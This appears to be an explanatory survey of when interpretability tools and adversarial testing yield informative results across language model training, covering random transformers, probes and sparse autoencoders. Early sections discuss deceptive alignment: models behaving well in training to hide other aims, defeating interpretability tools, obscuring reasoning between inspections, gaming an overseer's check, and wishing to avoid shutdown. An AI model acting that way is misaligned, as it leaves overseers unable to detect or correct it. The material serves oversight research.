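# When Interpretability and Adversarial Testing Become Meaningful During Language Model Training

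## The claim that a model near initialisation cannot be overseen

A large language model is a computer program that continues text. Its developers start from random numbers and adjust them, over many thousands of small steps, until the program predicts text well, rather than writing its behaviour by hand. Further training can turn it into an assistant that answers questions or an agent that carries out tasks. The finished system can have properties that nobody intended and that its ordinary answers do not reveal. The two main ways to look for them are studying the computations inside the model (interpretability) and searching for inputs on which it behaves badly (adversarial testing).

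Interpretability and adversarial testing are useful only once a model contains something for them to find. A model starts training with random weights and ends with skills, knowledge and, some researchers fear, aims of its own. At some point in between, an overseer can begin to learn something from inspecting it, and whether that point comes early enough matters for AI safety.

### Training terms

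Most current language models are transformers, a type of neural network. A transformer takes in text as a sequence of tokens (words or pieces of words), turns each token into a list of numbers, and passes these lists through a stack of layers. In each layer, components called attention heads move information between positions in the text, and other components transform the list at each position separately. The last layer gives a probability for each possible next token.

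The weights are the adjustable numbers in those layers, often billions of them. They change during training and stay fixed afterwards. Activations are the numbers the layers compute for a particular input, so they differ from text to text. Much of interpretability consists of reading activations. In this field, a feature is a direction in the activations that represents some property of the input, such as being in French. A circuit is a set of components that together carry out an identifiable computation.

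Training usually begins with next-token prediction. The training program feeds the model a passage of tokens x₁, …, x_T and looks up, at each position, the probability that the model gave to the token that in fact came next. The loss is the average surprise:

L(θ) = −(1/T) Σₜ log p_θ(xₜ | x₁, …, xₜ₋₁)

Here θ stands for all the weights. Perfect prediction would give a loss of 0, and a model that spread its probability evenly over 50,000 tokens would have a loss of ln 50,000, or about 10.8. In each training step, gradient descent uses one batch of text to move every weight a little in the direction that lowers the loss.

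Initialisation is the state of the model at step 0, when its weights are random. A checkpoint is a copy of the weights saved at some later step, and a series of checkpoints lets researchers examine the model at different stages of training. Pretraining is the long first phase, in which the model learns to predict text from a very large corpus. Post-training is the later training that shapes the model into an assistant or agent, using methods such as imitating good answers and reinforcement learning, in which the model tries things and receives rewards.

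### Auditing a finished model and overseeing its training

The idea that a model can be too early in training to be inspected arose from a set of proposals for building advanced AI safely. *An overview of 11 proposals for building safe advanced AI* (Hubinger, 2020) compares these proposals and distinguishes two ways training can go wrong. The objective may be one that nobody would want a model to really pursue, which is a failure of outer alignment, or training may produce a model that scores well on the objective while pursuing something else, which is a failure of inner alignment. The ordinary loss measures only behaviour on the training data, so two models with the same loss can differ in their inner alignment. Most of the proposals therefore add a separate check on the model.

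In the simplest proposal, developers train an agent in an environment that rewards honesty and cooperation, and people examine it with transparency tools and adversarial training only after that training ends. If they find a problem, they discard the model and start again. Hubinger thought this audit could plausibly catch a model that had learned a proxy for the intended objective. He thought it was unlikely to catch deceptive alignment, in which a model behaves well in training because it expects this to protect a different aim, since such a model may try to trick the tools. He wrote that developers would probably have to build the checks into the training process to catch deception.

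Intermittent oversight is one way to inspect a model during training. A person H answers questions with the help of the current model M, a combination Hubinger calls Amp(M), for "amplified". Training makes M imitate Amp(M). The improved M then makes Amp(M) better, which gives M a new target to imitate, and the process repeats. Whenever the target changes, Amp(M) also inspects M for signs of deception or other catastrophic behaviour. The overseer is then at least as strong as any target M has learned to imitate, though M itself may end up stronger. The gaps between inspections are a weakness, because a model that becomes deceptive during one has time to obscure its reasoning before the next inspection. A variant called relaxed adversarial training removes these gaps by adding the overseer's verdict to the loss, but M may then learn to pass the check without having the property it is meant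 to test for.

In *A transparency and interpretability tech tree* (2022), Hubinger again distinguished understanding a trained model by inspection from understanding when and why its features emerge during training. Developers who cannot watch how the internal structure responds to training have to get that structure right on the first try. He also argued that a deceptive model could defeat interpretability tools more easily than gradient descent could. For example, the model could commit to behaving well until something very strange happens, which would require almost no knowledge of the tools. He was more hopeful about checking for precursors of deception, such as planning far ahead, while the model is still harmless. This method fails if deception can arise without the precursor.

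All of these considerations move the inspection earlier. Taken to the limit, they would have it begin at step 0.

### The 2022 argument

Peter Barnett's post *Doing oversight from the very start of training seems hard* appeared on the Alignment Forum, a website for alignment research, on 20 September 2022. It is short and informal, and reports no experiments. Barnett describes all but two of Hubinger's eleven proposals as an outer alignment scheme "with some kind of oversight strapped on". He does not name the two exceptions, but they are probably microscope AI and STEM AI. In microscope AI, people study a predictive model to learn about its data and never let it act. STEM AI trains a model on science and mathematics alone. However, both proposals also rely on transparency tools.

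Barnett uses "oversight" to mean that something with access to a model's internals checks it for misalignment, even when the model's behaviour on the training data looks fine. His examples are transparency tools, adversarial inputs that might trick a misaligned model into revealing itself, and relaxed adversarial training. The forum's tag page *AI Oversight* adopted his definition on the same day.

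Barnett starts with the case for early oversight. If oversight begins late, the model may already be deceptive. The tools are then much less likely to work, either because the model can hide its reasoning or because the overseer is itself a misaligned model. He pictures training as a path through the space of possible weights. Some regions of that space contain deceptive models, and oversight should steer the path around them. The same picture applies if the regions to avoid are instead those where a model behaves unacceptably on some reasonable inputs.

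Barnett argues that oversight fails at the start of training because a model near initialisation is "a random soup of tensors" (arrays of numbers). It has no coherent features or algorithms for interpretability tools to detect, and adversarial testers cannot find an input that produces bad behaviour because every input produces a string of random tokens. Barnett adds that a person is far more capable than an untrained network but still cannot oversee it, because a model must reach some minimal level of capability before oversight, or even the word "alignment", makes sense.

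A model near initialisation also cannot help people oversee it. Barnett expects powerful models to be too large and complicated for people to check alone, and many proposals rely on the model under inspection to help. At step 0, Amp(M) is a person assisted by a model that outputs noise. A useful assistant must at least handle coherent text and have a fair idea of what people find acceptable, and models learn both in pretraining.

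Barnett concludes that some pretraining must happen first without this kind of oversight, and that everything then depends on that pretraining not introducing misalignment. He does not say how much pretraining is needed or how anyone would verify that it was harmless.

One commenter on the post wondered whether an overseer could settle for verifying that the model is either random or a very sophisticated hidden attack, and then rule out the attack because the model has had too little training to contain one. On this view, the emptiness of an untrained model is itself reassuring. Another commenter expected no particular challenge from starting oversight at the beginning of training, arguing that capabilities grow smoothly and fairly predictably with scale and training, and that developers can use a previous or smaller model as overseer. This is a good answer to the question of who oversees,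 but it does not address what there is to see, since even a better overseer would find only random weights.

The first reply suggests a more exact way to state the problem. Let s₁ be the earliest training step at which a given tool provides any useful information about a dangerous property, and let s₂ be the step from which the model can defeat that tool. Oversight with that tool then needs at least one check between s₁ and s₂. Barnett argues for starting early because s₂ may come soon, and against starting at step 0 because s₁ is greater than zero. These arguments are compatible as long as s₁ comes first. If s₂ comes first, no schedule of checks will work, and the developers need a different tool or a different way of training. The post contains no estimate of either step.

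### What evidence could test

Barnett's claim combines several statements that could turn out true or false separately.

| Part of the claim | What would count against it |
|---|---|
| An untrained model contains no coherent features or algorithms | Structure in random networks that carries information about the input, or that shapes what the model learns later |
| Interpretability tools have nothing to report on it | Tools that report features or explanations anyway |
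| Adversarial inputs draw only random tokens from it | Regularities in an untrained model's output, or inputs that steer it |
| A model this young cannot help to oversee itself, which leaves it without an adequate overseer | An older or separately trained model that does the job |
| Enough pretraining for oversight can come before misalignment does | A dangerous disposition that forms before the tools work |

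Claims about what a model contains are easily confused with claims about what tools report. Whether a tool for finding features returns nothing on a network that has none depends on the tool, so researchers have to check this for each one. An overseer who gets a plausible finding from such a network is worse off than one who gets no finding.

A negative result is reassuring only to the extent that the tool would have detected the property if it had been there. Twelve days before Barnett's post, Hubinger's *Monitoring for deceptive alignment* asked DeepMind, OpenAI and Anthropic to commit to looking for deceptive alignment in their models and for precursors such as a wish to avoid shutdown. Hubinger thought that most direct tests for deception would almost certainly come out negative on the models of the day, and that safety work should look like running many negative experiments. This is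 a sensible habit, but a model that could not yet have these properties would test negative whatever direction training was taking.

Barnett also writes of a single minimal level of capability. It seems more useful to define a minimum competence for each tool and target, where the target is what the tool is meant to detect, such as a feature, an algorithm or a disposition. This minimum is the least ability a model needs before the tool's result is informative about that target. A test for grammatical knowledge and a test for deception may become informative at different training steps.

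### Three conditions for an informative result

The word "informative" can carry this weight only with a definition. A result from a tool at a given checkpoint is informative if:

1. the target exists in the model at that checkpoint (or, for a negative result, could already exist there);
2. the result differs from what the same tool returns on a null model, a comparison model with nothing learned in it, usually the same architecture with random weights;
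3. the result bears on how the model will behave later.

No published standard sets out these conditions together. They are a working distinction, and researchers could reasonably draw the lines elsewhere.

*How Much Do Circuits Tell Us?* (2026) illustrates the need for a target. It studied ten checkpoints of OLMo-2-1B, an open model with about a billion weights, from a training run of roughly four trillion tokens. To test whether a circuit is necessary for a task, the researchers disabled it and measured how far accuracy fell. For most of the run, accuracy on addition, school science questions and a simple colour-copying test stayed near chance, so disabling a circuit could not lower it much. Accuracy jumped only in a late phase with curated data and a falling learning rate, rising from 2% to 37% on addition, from 27% to 60% on the easier science questions and from 38% to 98% on colour copying.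 A small drop in accuracy at an earlier checkpoint is therefore weak evidence about whether the circuit mattered. Accuracy near chance also doesn't prove that no part of the mechanism had formed.

Comparison with a null model guards against findings that come from the tool rather than the model being studied. *The Dead Salmons of AI Interpretability* (2025) takes its name from a 2009 study that put a dead salmon in a brain scanner, showed it photographs of people, and found with the standard analysis that some of its brain regions predicted social emotions. The AI counterpart is a randomly initialised copy of BERT, an early transformer language model. The researchers fed it 300 sentences from film reviews and trained a probe, a small classifier, to read from its activations whether a review was positive. The probe achieved nontrivial accuracy even though the network had learned nothing. Such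 a result may show that information about the sentence survives random layers, but it does not show that the network computes sentiment. A partly trained checkpoint can also serve as the null model, which suits studies of training because the comparison then isolates what the model has learned since that checkpoint. The paper treats passing such a test as a low bar.

A result can meet both of these conditions and still fail the third. *In-context learning* is the ability to pick up a task from examples in the input without any change to the weights. In *The Transient Nature of Emergent In-Context Learning in Transformers* (2023), small transformers developed this ability when trained on artificial sequences of examples and labels. Earlier work in the same setting had stopped training at 500,000 steps, before the ability peaked. With much longer training, the ability disappeared and the models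 came to rely on associations stored in their weights, while the training loss kept falling. An overseer who tested at the peak would have found a real ability that an untrained network lacks, but would have been wrong to expect it in the finished model.

The example comes from a synthetic task, and in-context learning does not inevitably disappear. *Strategy Coopetition Explains the Emergence and Transience of In-Context Learning* (Singh, Moskovitz and colleagues, 2025) describes a set-up in which it persists. The paper also reports that in-context learning shares parts of its circuitry with the strategy that replaces it. A test at the peak of in-context learning could therefore have given an overseer some information about the later model, but it would not have supported the conclusion the overseer would have drawn.

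Real language models show related changes. In *Copying Before Suppression* (2026), early checkpoints perform below chance on a task because they copy a repeated name. The computation that suppresses this error and supports the correct answer in the mature model is still weak at that stage. An accurate description of the early mechanism would be misleading as a description of the later one. *Learning to Read Out* (2026) suggests how common such turnover may be. In one dictionary of features fitted across the checkpoints of Pythia-1B, another open model, about 24% of the features peaked early and then decayed. Few features in OLMo-2-7B did so, possibly because its available checkpoints omit the first 150 steps.

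A finding can meet the third condition without persisting, because an early structure that vanishes can still bear on later behaviour if it reliably precedes that behaviour. Some internal changes do precede improvements in ability. *Understanding AI from the Inside* (2026), a review of interpretability for AI safety, describes one study in which attention patterns that track syntax formed before a model improved on a grammar benchmark, and another in which circuits for recalling facts formed while the model's factual knowledge had plateaued, shortly before it rose. In both cases, testing behaviour alone would have alerted the overseer later.

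## What an untrained transformer contains

A transformer can contain structure at step 0, before any training, because its activations depend on the input as well as the weights. Barnett's "random soup of tensors" describes only the weights of an untrained model.

### One token's path through random weights

Zhong and Andreas (2024), in *Algorithmic Capabilities of Random Transformers*, set the starting weights with a common recipe from GPT-2, a language model OpenAI released in 2019. Most weights are drawn at random from a normal distribution with mean 0 and standard deviation 0.02, with smaller values in some layers. Suppose such a network has a vocabulary of 50,000 tokens and represents each token with 1,024 numbers. The token "cat" starts as a list of 1,024 random numbers, called its embedding, and the network adds a second random list for the token's position in the text. Because the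 embeddings are random, the one for "cat" is no more likely to be close to the one for "dog" than to the one for "Tuesday".

A step called layer normalisation first rescales each token's list of numbers so that its entries have a variance of about 1. An attention head then multiplies the list by random matrices to produce a query and a key. The match between one token's query and another's key decides how much the first takes from the second. Each entry of the query or key is a sum of 1,024 random products, with a standard deviation of 0.02 × √1,024 = 0.64. The matching score has a standard deviation of 0.64², or about 0.41. In a passage of 100 tokens, uniform attention would give each token a weight of 1%. With scores this small, about two thirds of the weights lie between 0.6% and 1.4%, so the head roughly averages the passage.

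The other half of the layer is a small network called an MLP. It multiplies the list at each position by a random matrix, applies a simple nonlinear function and multiplies the result by a second random matrix. Attention and the MLP each add their output to a running total called the residual stream, so the original embedding remains one term of the sum at every layer.

A final random matrix turns the list into one score per token in the vocabulary, again with a standard deviation s of about 0.64. If the scores are roughly normal and unrelated to the correct answer, the expected loss is

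ln 50,000 + s²/2 ≈ 10.82 + 0.20 = 11.02 nats,

where a nat is the unit of loss under natural logarithms. The untrained model therefore does slightly worse than uniform guessing. Even its top-scoring token has a probability of only about 0.025%, some twelve times the uniform value. *Causal Estimation of Tokenisation Bias* (2025) assumes an exactly uniform output in a theorem about untrained models, and for the loss this is close enough.

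An untrained transformer can rank some tokens first far more often than others, even when its probabilities are nearly even. Li, Tong and colleagues (2026), in *Transformers Are Born Biased*, fed random token sequences to untrained transformers and recorded the top-scoring next token. In a GPT-2-style model with 1.2 billion weights, a single token came top for 10.2% of the sequences, where an even spread would give 0.002%. Changing the random seed changed which token came top most often. The effect was far weaker in a small model built like LLaMA-2, where no token came top for more than 0.1% of the sequences. The paper describes the favoured tokens as orders of magnitude more probable, but this experiment counted how often each token came top, and a token can do so often with a probability well below 1%. Barnett's claim that an untrained model produces random tokens is therefore nearly right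 if a program samples from the probabilities, but less so if it always takes the top token.

Li and colleagues trace the bias to the MLPs. Two unrelated inputs have an average cosine similarity of 0. ReLU, a common nonlinear function, sets negative entries to zero, so the outputs tend to point in similar directions and their expected similarity rises to 1/π, or about 0.32. In a plain stack of these layers, it climbs towards 1. In a 12-layer model with the usual residual stream and normalisation, the average similarity between the final states of different inputs was 0.46. It was 0.25 with MLPs alone and almost zero with attention alone, which suggests that attention amplifies the similarity but does not create it. The shared direction depends on the random seed, and the model tends to predict whichever token's output weights happen to align with it.

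The paper also reports that traces of this step-0 bias last through training and can be used to tell apart finished models that differ only in their random seed. These traces have not been shown to predict whether a model will behave well.

### How much of the input survives

The network gives "cat" the same embedding every time. The numbers in it are arbitrary, but they identify the word, and later layers can use them. *Emergent Semantics Beyond Token Embeddings* (2025) trained a transformer whose token embeddings were fixed images of random black-and-white noise. The model still learned, but significantly more slowly than with ordinary embeddings.

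Random matrices also roughly preserve distances. If W has m rows of independent entries with mean 0 and variance 1/m, then for any two lists x and y

E‖Wx − Wy‖² = ‖x − y‖².

With m = 1,024, the squared distance typically differs from this value by about 4%. A different variance scales all distances by the same factor. Such a step therefore roughly preserves which inputs are close together and which are far apart. Because attention is nearly uniform, a late position in the text also contains a rough average of the words before it, which carries some information about the topic.

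In principle, an untrained transformer keeps all the information in its prompt. *Language Models are Injective and Hence Invertible* (Nikolaou, Mencattini et al., 2025) proves that two different prompts almost surely produce different states at the last token. The proof treats the distance between the two states as a function of the weights. For standard components this function is real-analytic, a strong form of smoothness, so it is either zero for all weights or zero only on a set of weights with no volume. One hand-built setting of the weights that gives the prompts different states rules out the first case. In the second case, randomly drawn weights have probability 0 of landing in the set where the distance is zero. *The Non-Linear Representation Dilemma* (2025) gives a similar proof for each layer.

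However, two states can differ and still be too close together to be useful. Perfectly uniform attention passes on only the average of the tokens, and in a deep stack this can make every position look alike, a failure called rank collapse. *Signal Propagation in Transformers* (Noci, Anagnostidis et al., 2022) showed that rank collapse also hinders training, because the gradients for queries and keys vanish. Scaling the residual branches to suit the depth prevents this collapse. *Two failure modes of deep transformers and how to avoid them* (2025) also finds that sufficiently strong residual connections keep tokens distinct, and that models that start out collapsed fail to train. A network that later trains successfully has therefore probably kept a usable amount of information about its input at step 0.

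### Superposition

Activations can have a finer structure than distances between inputs. In superposition, a layer represents more features than it has neurons, which is possible because only a few features are active at a time. A standard model of this is

x = Dz + ε,

where z is a long list of feature strengths, nearly all of them zero or close to it, each column of D is the direction of one feature, and ε is a little noise. If x has 1,024 entries, z may have tens of thousands. Multiplying by a weight matrix W gives

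Wx = (WD)z + Wε.

The same few features are active, but they now point along the columns of WD. The result is still a sparse mixture, whether W is random or trained.

The algebra covers only linear steps. In *Automated Interpretability Metrics Do Not Distinguish Trained and Random Transformers*, Heap, Lawson and colleagues (2025) used toy models to examine the effect of a random MLP's nonlinear function. In the simplest, they projected three sparse features into two dimensions, so that the data points formed arms, and passed 10,000 points through an untrained two-layer MLP. The arms were still visible in the output, with fewer points between them than in the input. This suggested that the network might sharpen the sparse structure as well as preserve it.

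They then measured sparsity with sparse autoencoders (SAEs), networks that learn a large dictionary of directions and rewrite each activation as a sum of a few entries. The more sparsely an SAE can reconstruct the data at a given accuracy, the more superposition the data appears to contain. On the raw inputs, the SAEs did far better with artificial superposed data than with Gaussian noise of the same mean and spread. After the inputs passed through a random MLP, the SAEs did almost equally well on both, and the outputs looked fairly sparse in both cases, so a random network can apparently produce this kind of sparsity from noise.

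The first result was weaker for language data. In a test with a single random seed, GloVe vectors, an older set of trained word embeddings, were only somewhat more compressible than matched noise, and a random MLP made them appear sparser too. Heap and colleagues suggest that preservation and amplification may explain why SAEs score well on untrained transformers, but leave open which matters more. The difference matters to an overseer because preserved features come from the text, while a random MLP may create features that correspond to nothing in it.

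### Training only the embeddings

The strongest challenge to the "soup" description comes from Zhong and Andreas. They froze a transformer's attention and MLP weights at their random starting values and trained only the embeddings, meaning the vectors that represent input tokens and positions and the matrix that produces output scores. For addition modulo 199, they trained about 204,000 parameters and left 25 million frozen. The other tasks were adding two ten-digit numbers, finding the value paired with a marker in a list of up to 30 pairs, and judging whether up to 60 parentheses balance.

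The table gives median test accuracy over ten runs of two-layer models. Width is the length of the list that represents each token.

| Task | Embeddings only, width 1,024 | Output matrix only, width 1,024 | Embeddings only, width 16 | All weights, width 16 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Modular addition | 100% | 0.4% | 1.3% | 97.2% |
| Finding a paired value | 100% | 17.7% | 7.5% | 12.0% |
| Ten-digit addition | 100% | 27.3% | 26.6% | 67.5% |
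| Balancing parentheses | 100% | 92.3% | 87.3% | 100% |

The second column gives results when only the read-out from the random network's activations is trained and the input embeddings stay fixed. On modular addition, such a model reached 47.9% accuracy on the training examples and 0.4% on new ones, so it had memorised some answers without learning to add. The activations of an untrained network therefore contain the two numbers, but not their sum in a form that a simple read-out can use.

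When the input embeddings were trained too, the models resembled fully trained ones. The embeddings for modular addition formed circles, and the model that looked up paired values had attention patterns like those of induction heads, which find an earlier occurrence of the current token and make the token that followed it a more likely prediction. Zhong and Andreas explain this as subspace selection, in which training finds embeddings that confine the activations to a few directions where the random weights happen to perform the right computation. On modular addition, ten directions accounted for 73% of the variation in the input embeddings, compared with 42% in a fully trained model. A wider network has more directions to choose from, which would explain why a width of 16 was not enough.

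The method did much worse on tasks that required storing a lot of information. On a memorisation test, models with frozen weights learned 4.5% of the associations, while fully trained ones learned 80.5%. On simple children's stories, a frozen model of width 512 reached a loss of 2.64, about the same as a fully trained model of width 32. The best fully trained models reached 1.35. The frozen model's text was largely grammatical but made little sense.

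Depth is a further limit. In *Is Random Attention Sufficient for Sequence Modeling?*, Dong, Noci and colleagues (2025) found that embedding-only training solved ten-digit addition perfectly with two layers but reached only 23.5% accuracy with eight and 22.9% with sixteen. They attribute the drop to rank collapse. *Borrowed Geometry* (2026) froze a much wider six-layer random transformer, which did worse on three tasks than a frozen slice of Gemma, a pretrained language model. On one task the random transformer's loss stayed at chance for 50,000 training steps. On the other two, copying and addition, it learned something but levelled off at a higher loss than the Gemma slice.

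Random weights work better when training can adjust more of the network around them. Dong and colleagues also froze only the query and key matrices and trained everything else. These models formed induction heads and predicted text almost as well as ordinary models, with a loss of 3.16 against 3.05 on a corpus of educational web pages. Induction heads can therefore form without learned queries and keys, but this doesn't show that they were present at step 0, because training the rest of the network changes the inputs to the random matrices.

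### Whether the algorithm was already there

Zhong and Andreas conclude that some algorithmic capabilities are present before training and need only a suitable encoding of the input. Later theory casts doubt on the word "present". Liu, Andoni and Hsu (2026), in *Fixed Universal Transformers*, prove that a sufficiently wide random transformer can, with probability 1, reproduce any transformer in a class of smaller ones, given the right embedding. They compare the embedding to a program and the random weights to the computer that runs it. *Training-Free Universal Approximation by Prompting Random Transformers* (2026) has a related result in which even the embeddings are random and the program is a soft prompt, a series of freely chosen lists of numbers fed to the network alongside its input.

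If the same random weights can add numbers, balance parentheses or emulate any other small transformer, depending on the embedding, then they contain addition only in the sense that a new computer contains every program it could run. The embedding determines which algorithm the weights carry out, and in these experiments training produced the embedding.

The universality theorem's conditions are also far from those of practical models. The required width grows exponentially with depth, and the proof does not cover standard layer normalisation. Liu and colleagues derive a minimum width for any construction that, like theirs, copies the target's attention patterns. This minimum is H^(L/2), where H is the number of heads per layer and L is the number of layers. The smallest GPT-2 has 12 heads per layer and 12 layers, which gives a minimum of about 3 million, but its actual width is 768.

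Barnett was right that an untrained model has no learned algorithm for a tool to find, but wrong to suggest that it has no coherent features. Directions that represent properties of the input already exist at step 0, and many of them come from the text the overseer feeds in. An overseer who finds one learns about the text, and perhaps about the architecture and seed, but not about what training will do to the model.

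## What probes and sparse autoencoders report on an untrained model

Interpretability tools usually return results even on an untrained model, because its activations carry information from the input text. Comparing a result with one from a null model can show whether it depends on training.

### The test's origin in image classifiers

Some early studies of language models already used random networks as baselines. Adebayo, Gilmer and colleagues (2018), in *Sanity Checks for Saliency Maps*, turned the comparison into a general test for explanation methods. A saliency method takes an image and a classifier and returns a map of the pixels that mattered most to the classifier's answer. The simplest such map is the gradient

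E(x) = ∂S(x)/∂x,

which measures how much the score S for a class would change if each pixel in the image x changed slightly.

The researchers replaced a trained classifier's weights with random ones, layer by layer from the output back to the input, and recomputed the maps at each stage. The plain gradient maps changed, and so did those from GradCAM, which uses gradients at the last convolutional layer. Guided backpropagation, which sets negative gradients to zero as it works back through the network, produced nearly the same map even when every weight was random. Its maps look convincing because they trace the outlines of objects, but an ordinary edge detector produces very similar images without using a classifier.

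With two other methods, integrated gradients and the product of gradient and input, a bird's outline stayed visible in the map after several blocks of the network had been randomized. But the signs of the map's entries, which show whether a pixel counted for or against the class, soon bore no relation to the original signs, a change that someone judging the maps by eye could easily have missed.

In a further test, the researchers shuffled the training labels and trained classifiers on them to over 95% training accuracy. These classifiers had memorised their examples and did no better than chance on new images. Guided backpropagation still marked most of a handwritten digit as evidence for the classifier's answer.

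The outcome of the test also depends on the images. *Revisiting Sanity Checks for Saliency Maps* (2021) used artificial images containing several objects, only one of which determined the label, and found that both guided backpropagation and the plain gradient passed. A tool that passes on one kind of data may fail on another, so an overseer would need to repeat the test for each new kind.

### Probes and memorised words

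To train a probe, researchers collect activations from many sentences, label each one with the property of interest, such as whether the word there is a noun, and fit the classifier while leaving the model's own weights unchanged. For an activation h, a linear probe computes

p(label | h) = softmax(Ah + b),

where softmax turns scores into probabilities and training adjusts only the matrix A and the list b. An MLP probe adds a hidden layer:

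p(label | h) = softmax(W₂ g(W₁h)),

where g sets negative numbers to zero.

Both kinds of probe can score well on a random network. Word identity survives the random layers, and most English words have one usual part of speech, so a probe can learn each word's usual tag from its own training data. The grammatical information comes from the labels in that data, and the network only provides a way to tell words apart.

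Hewitt and Liang (2019), in *Designing and Interpreting Probes with Control Tasks*, devised a way to measure this memorising. For every word in the vocabulary, they drew one of 45 part-of-speech tags at random and gave it to every occurrence of that word. "Cat" might always count as a verb and "ran" as a number. Grammar is no help with such a control task, so a probe can succeed only by recognising each word and memorising its tag. They defined

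selectivity = accuracy on the real task − accuracy on the control task.

On the first layer of ELMo, a 2018 language model that uses recurrent networks instead of a transformer, a linear probe tagged 97.2% of words correctly and scored 71.2% on the control task, for a selectivity of 26.0 points. An MLP probe with 1,000 hidden units scored 97.3% on the real task, but it also learned the control task's random tags with 92.8% accuracy, so its selectivity was only 4.5 points. Using far fewer hidden units raised the MLP's selectivity to 16.6 points while barely reducing its accuracy. Dropout, the usual way to restrain a probe, did not reliably help.

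Hewitt and Liang also probed a recurrent network with random weights that received ELMo's trained word vectors as input. The table compares it with ELMo's two layers on tagging and on predicting which other word in the sentence each word depends on. The control version of the second task assigns every word a random rule, such as "always choose the first word in the sentence". All figures are percentages or percentage points.

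| Network | Tagging accuracy | Tagging selectivity | Dependency accuracy | Dependency selectivity |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Untrained, on trained word vectors | 96.3 | 20.6 | 79.9 | −4.3 |
| ELMo, first layer | 97.2 | 26.0 | 89.7 | 6.7 |
| ELMo, second layer | 96.6 | 31.4 | 84.5 | 6.2 |

These results come from the simplest probes (linear for tagging, bilinear for dependencies). The untrained network's tagging accuracy was within 0.3 points of that of ELMo's second layer, and with an MLP probe it was slightly higher, at 97.1% against 97.0%. But selectivity was 10.8 points higher for the second layer, because word identity is harder to read from that layer and the probe has to rely on something else. A researcher who looked only at accuracy might conclude that the second layer had learned nothing about parts of speech.

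Even raw probe accuracy separates trained from untrained models on the dependency task, by 4.6 to 9.8 points. Memorising words helps less on this task because it is hard to tell from a word alone which other word it depends on. Raw accuracy is therefore least trustworthy when the property can mostly be predicted from the word itself. This could be true of many properties that matter to an overseer. For example, a probe for "dangerous content" may only be detecting dangerous words.

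A selectivity above zero is not enough either, since the untrained network reached 20.6 on tagging. The informative figure is the difference between the trained and untrained networks. This baseline was also not fully untrained, because its word vectors came from ELMo, whereas a model at step 0 has random ones.

Another remedy is to train the probe on less data. Hewitt and Liang recount that Zhang and Bowman (2018) found almost the same tagging accuracy for trained and untrained networks until they cut the probe's training set, after which the trained network did significantly better. A probe must see each word before it can memorise its tag, but it can learn a general pattern from fewer examples.

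### Objections to control tasks

*Information-Theoretic Probing for Linguistic Structure* (2020) agrees that probes need a baseline but argues that control tasks are a poor one. "Love" is a noun in some sentences and a verb in others, but a control task always gives it the same tag. The best way to solve a control task is to memorise each word's tag and guess the most common tag for unfamiliar words, which makes the task quite unlike language. The paper instead proposes control functions, which change the representation but not the labels.

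*Information-Theoretic Probing with Minimum Description Length* (2020) measures how many bits are needed to send the labels to someone who already has the activations. Memorising thousands of unrelated tags takes many bits even when the final accuracy is high, so the measure reflects how hard the labels are to learn from the activations. Probe settings can change selectivity a great deal, but they affect this measure less.

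A more basic problem appeared in *Probing via Prompting* (2022), which extracted the tags from a language model with a learned prompt instead of a separate classifier. This method scored 74.48% on random tags, only 19.80 points below its score on real ones. By selectivity it would have been the worst of the probes compared, but another test in the same paper ranked it the most selective. Activations that identify words help with random labels, which contradicts the assumption behind control tasks that any success on such labels must come from the probe. The activations of untrained networks identify words well.

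### Recent baselines for probes

Researchers still use control tasks and have adapted them to new settings. *Chain-of-Thought Hidden States Reveal Task-Solving Directions for Direct Answers* (2026) trained probes on hidden states from models' step-by-step reasoning to predict which states lead to success when transplanted. States from earlier positions succeeded more often, so a probe could do well using position alone. One control gave all states at a position the same random label, and another shuffled the real labels among the states at each position. The researchers measured selectivity in AUROC, the probability that a probe ranks a random positive example above a random negative one, which is 0.5 at chance and 1 for a perfect ranking. Against the shuffled control, selectivity was positive for all 50 probes in the main results, averaging 0.284 in one model and 0.263 in the other.

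*Reasoning Theater* (2026) used a less demanding control, a probe trained on random labels. Its main probe read many positions at once and predicted which answer DeepSeek-R1, a reasoning model, would finally give to a multiple-choice question. That probe was right 87.98% of the time, and the control scored 28.24%, about chance. The paper concludes that the probe reads out information already present and does not work out the answers itself. However, a probe that did work out the answers would also fail after training on random labels, because they have no pattern that carries over to new questions. A copy of the model with random weights would be a better check, because such a probe could still succeed on it.

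Researchers who follow a probe through training can also compare it with a classifier that doesn't use the model. *When Probing Accuracy Saturates, Fragility Resolves* (2026) probed pretraining checkpoints for moral distinctions. On its harder dataset, the probe had to beat a classifier using only weighted word counts by at least 10 percentage points. This guards against crediting the model with distinctions that can be drawn from the words alone, but it does not measure how much the architecture contributes before training.

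*The Dead Salmons of AI Interpretability* turns the random-model comparison into a formal hypothesis test. For probes, the test removed some false discoveries and substantially shrank the remaining effects. The paper's randomised BERT is an easy case because a standard correction for multiple comparisons removes the apparent finding. In harder cases, the effect is large compared with chance but no larger than in a random network. Researchers can also reinitialise only one block of a trained model, or keep its trained embeddings and randomise the rest, to learn where the information comes from.

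The comparison with an untrained model matters most at an early checkpoint, when an overseer is trying to find out what training has added. A control task alone could show that a probe is not merely memorising, but not whether the untrained model would have given the same result.

### Sparse autoencoders and their scores

Probes need labels, so an overseer must know in advance what to look for. A sparse autoencoder (SAE) needs none. For each activation x that a layer produces on a large body of text, it computes

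z = f(W_enc x + b_enc)

x̂ = W_dec z + b_dec.

The encoder W_enc produces z, a long list of mostly zero entries called latents. Each column of the decoder W_dec is the direction that belongs to one latent, and x̂ is the reconstruction of x. In its standard form, training minimises

E[‖x − x̂‖² + λ‖z‖₁],

where the first term penalises poor reconstruction and the second penalises having many active latents. A variant called TopK instead keeps the k largest latents for each token and sets the rest to zero.

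No one has a list of a real model's true features, so researchers judge SAEs by indirect scores. The most direct one measures reconstruction:

explained variance = 1 − E‖x − x̂‖² / E‖x − E[x]‖².

Explained variance is 1 for a perfect reconstruction and 0 for one no better than always returning the average activation. Another common score, loss recovered, measures how well the model still predicts text when the reconstruction replaces the original activation.

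Automated interpretability tests whether the latents make sense. A language model writes a short explanation of a latent based on passages that strongly activate it, and a language model then uses this explanation to predict where the latent is active. In the "fuzzing" version, the predictor is given passages with some tokens marked and judges whether the latent was active on those tokens. The latent's score is the predictor's AUROC over many passages.

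All of these scores are easy to compute on a random model because training an SAE requires only activations. A high score could therefore reflect the statistics of the text.

### SAEs trained on random transformers

Heap and colleagues ran this test on Pythia models with 70 million to 6.9 billion weights. They trained separate SAEs at layers throughout each model on 100 million tokens of text. Each SAE had 64 times as many latents as the activation had entries, with 32 active per token. The researchers compared the trained models with four alternatives:

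- the original checkpoint at step 0
- a model in which random numbers, with the same mean and variance as each trained weight matrix, replaced all the weights
- the same, but with the trained embedding and output matrices left in place
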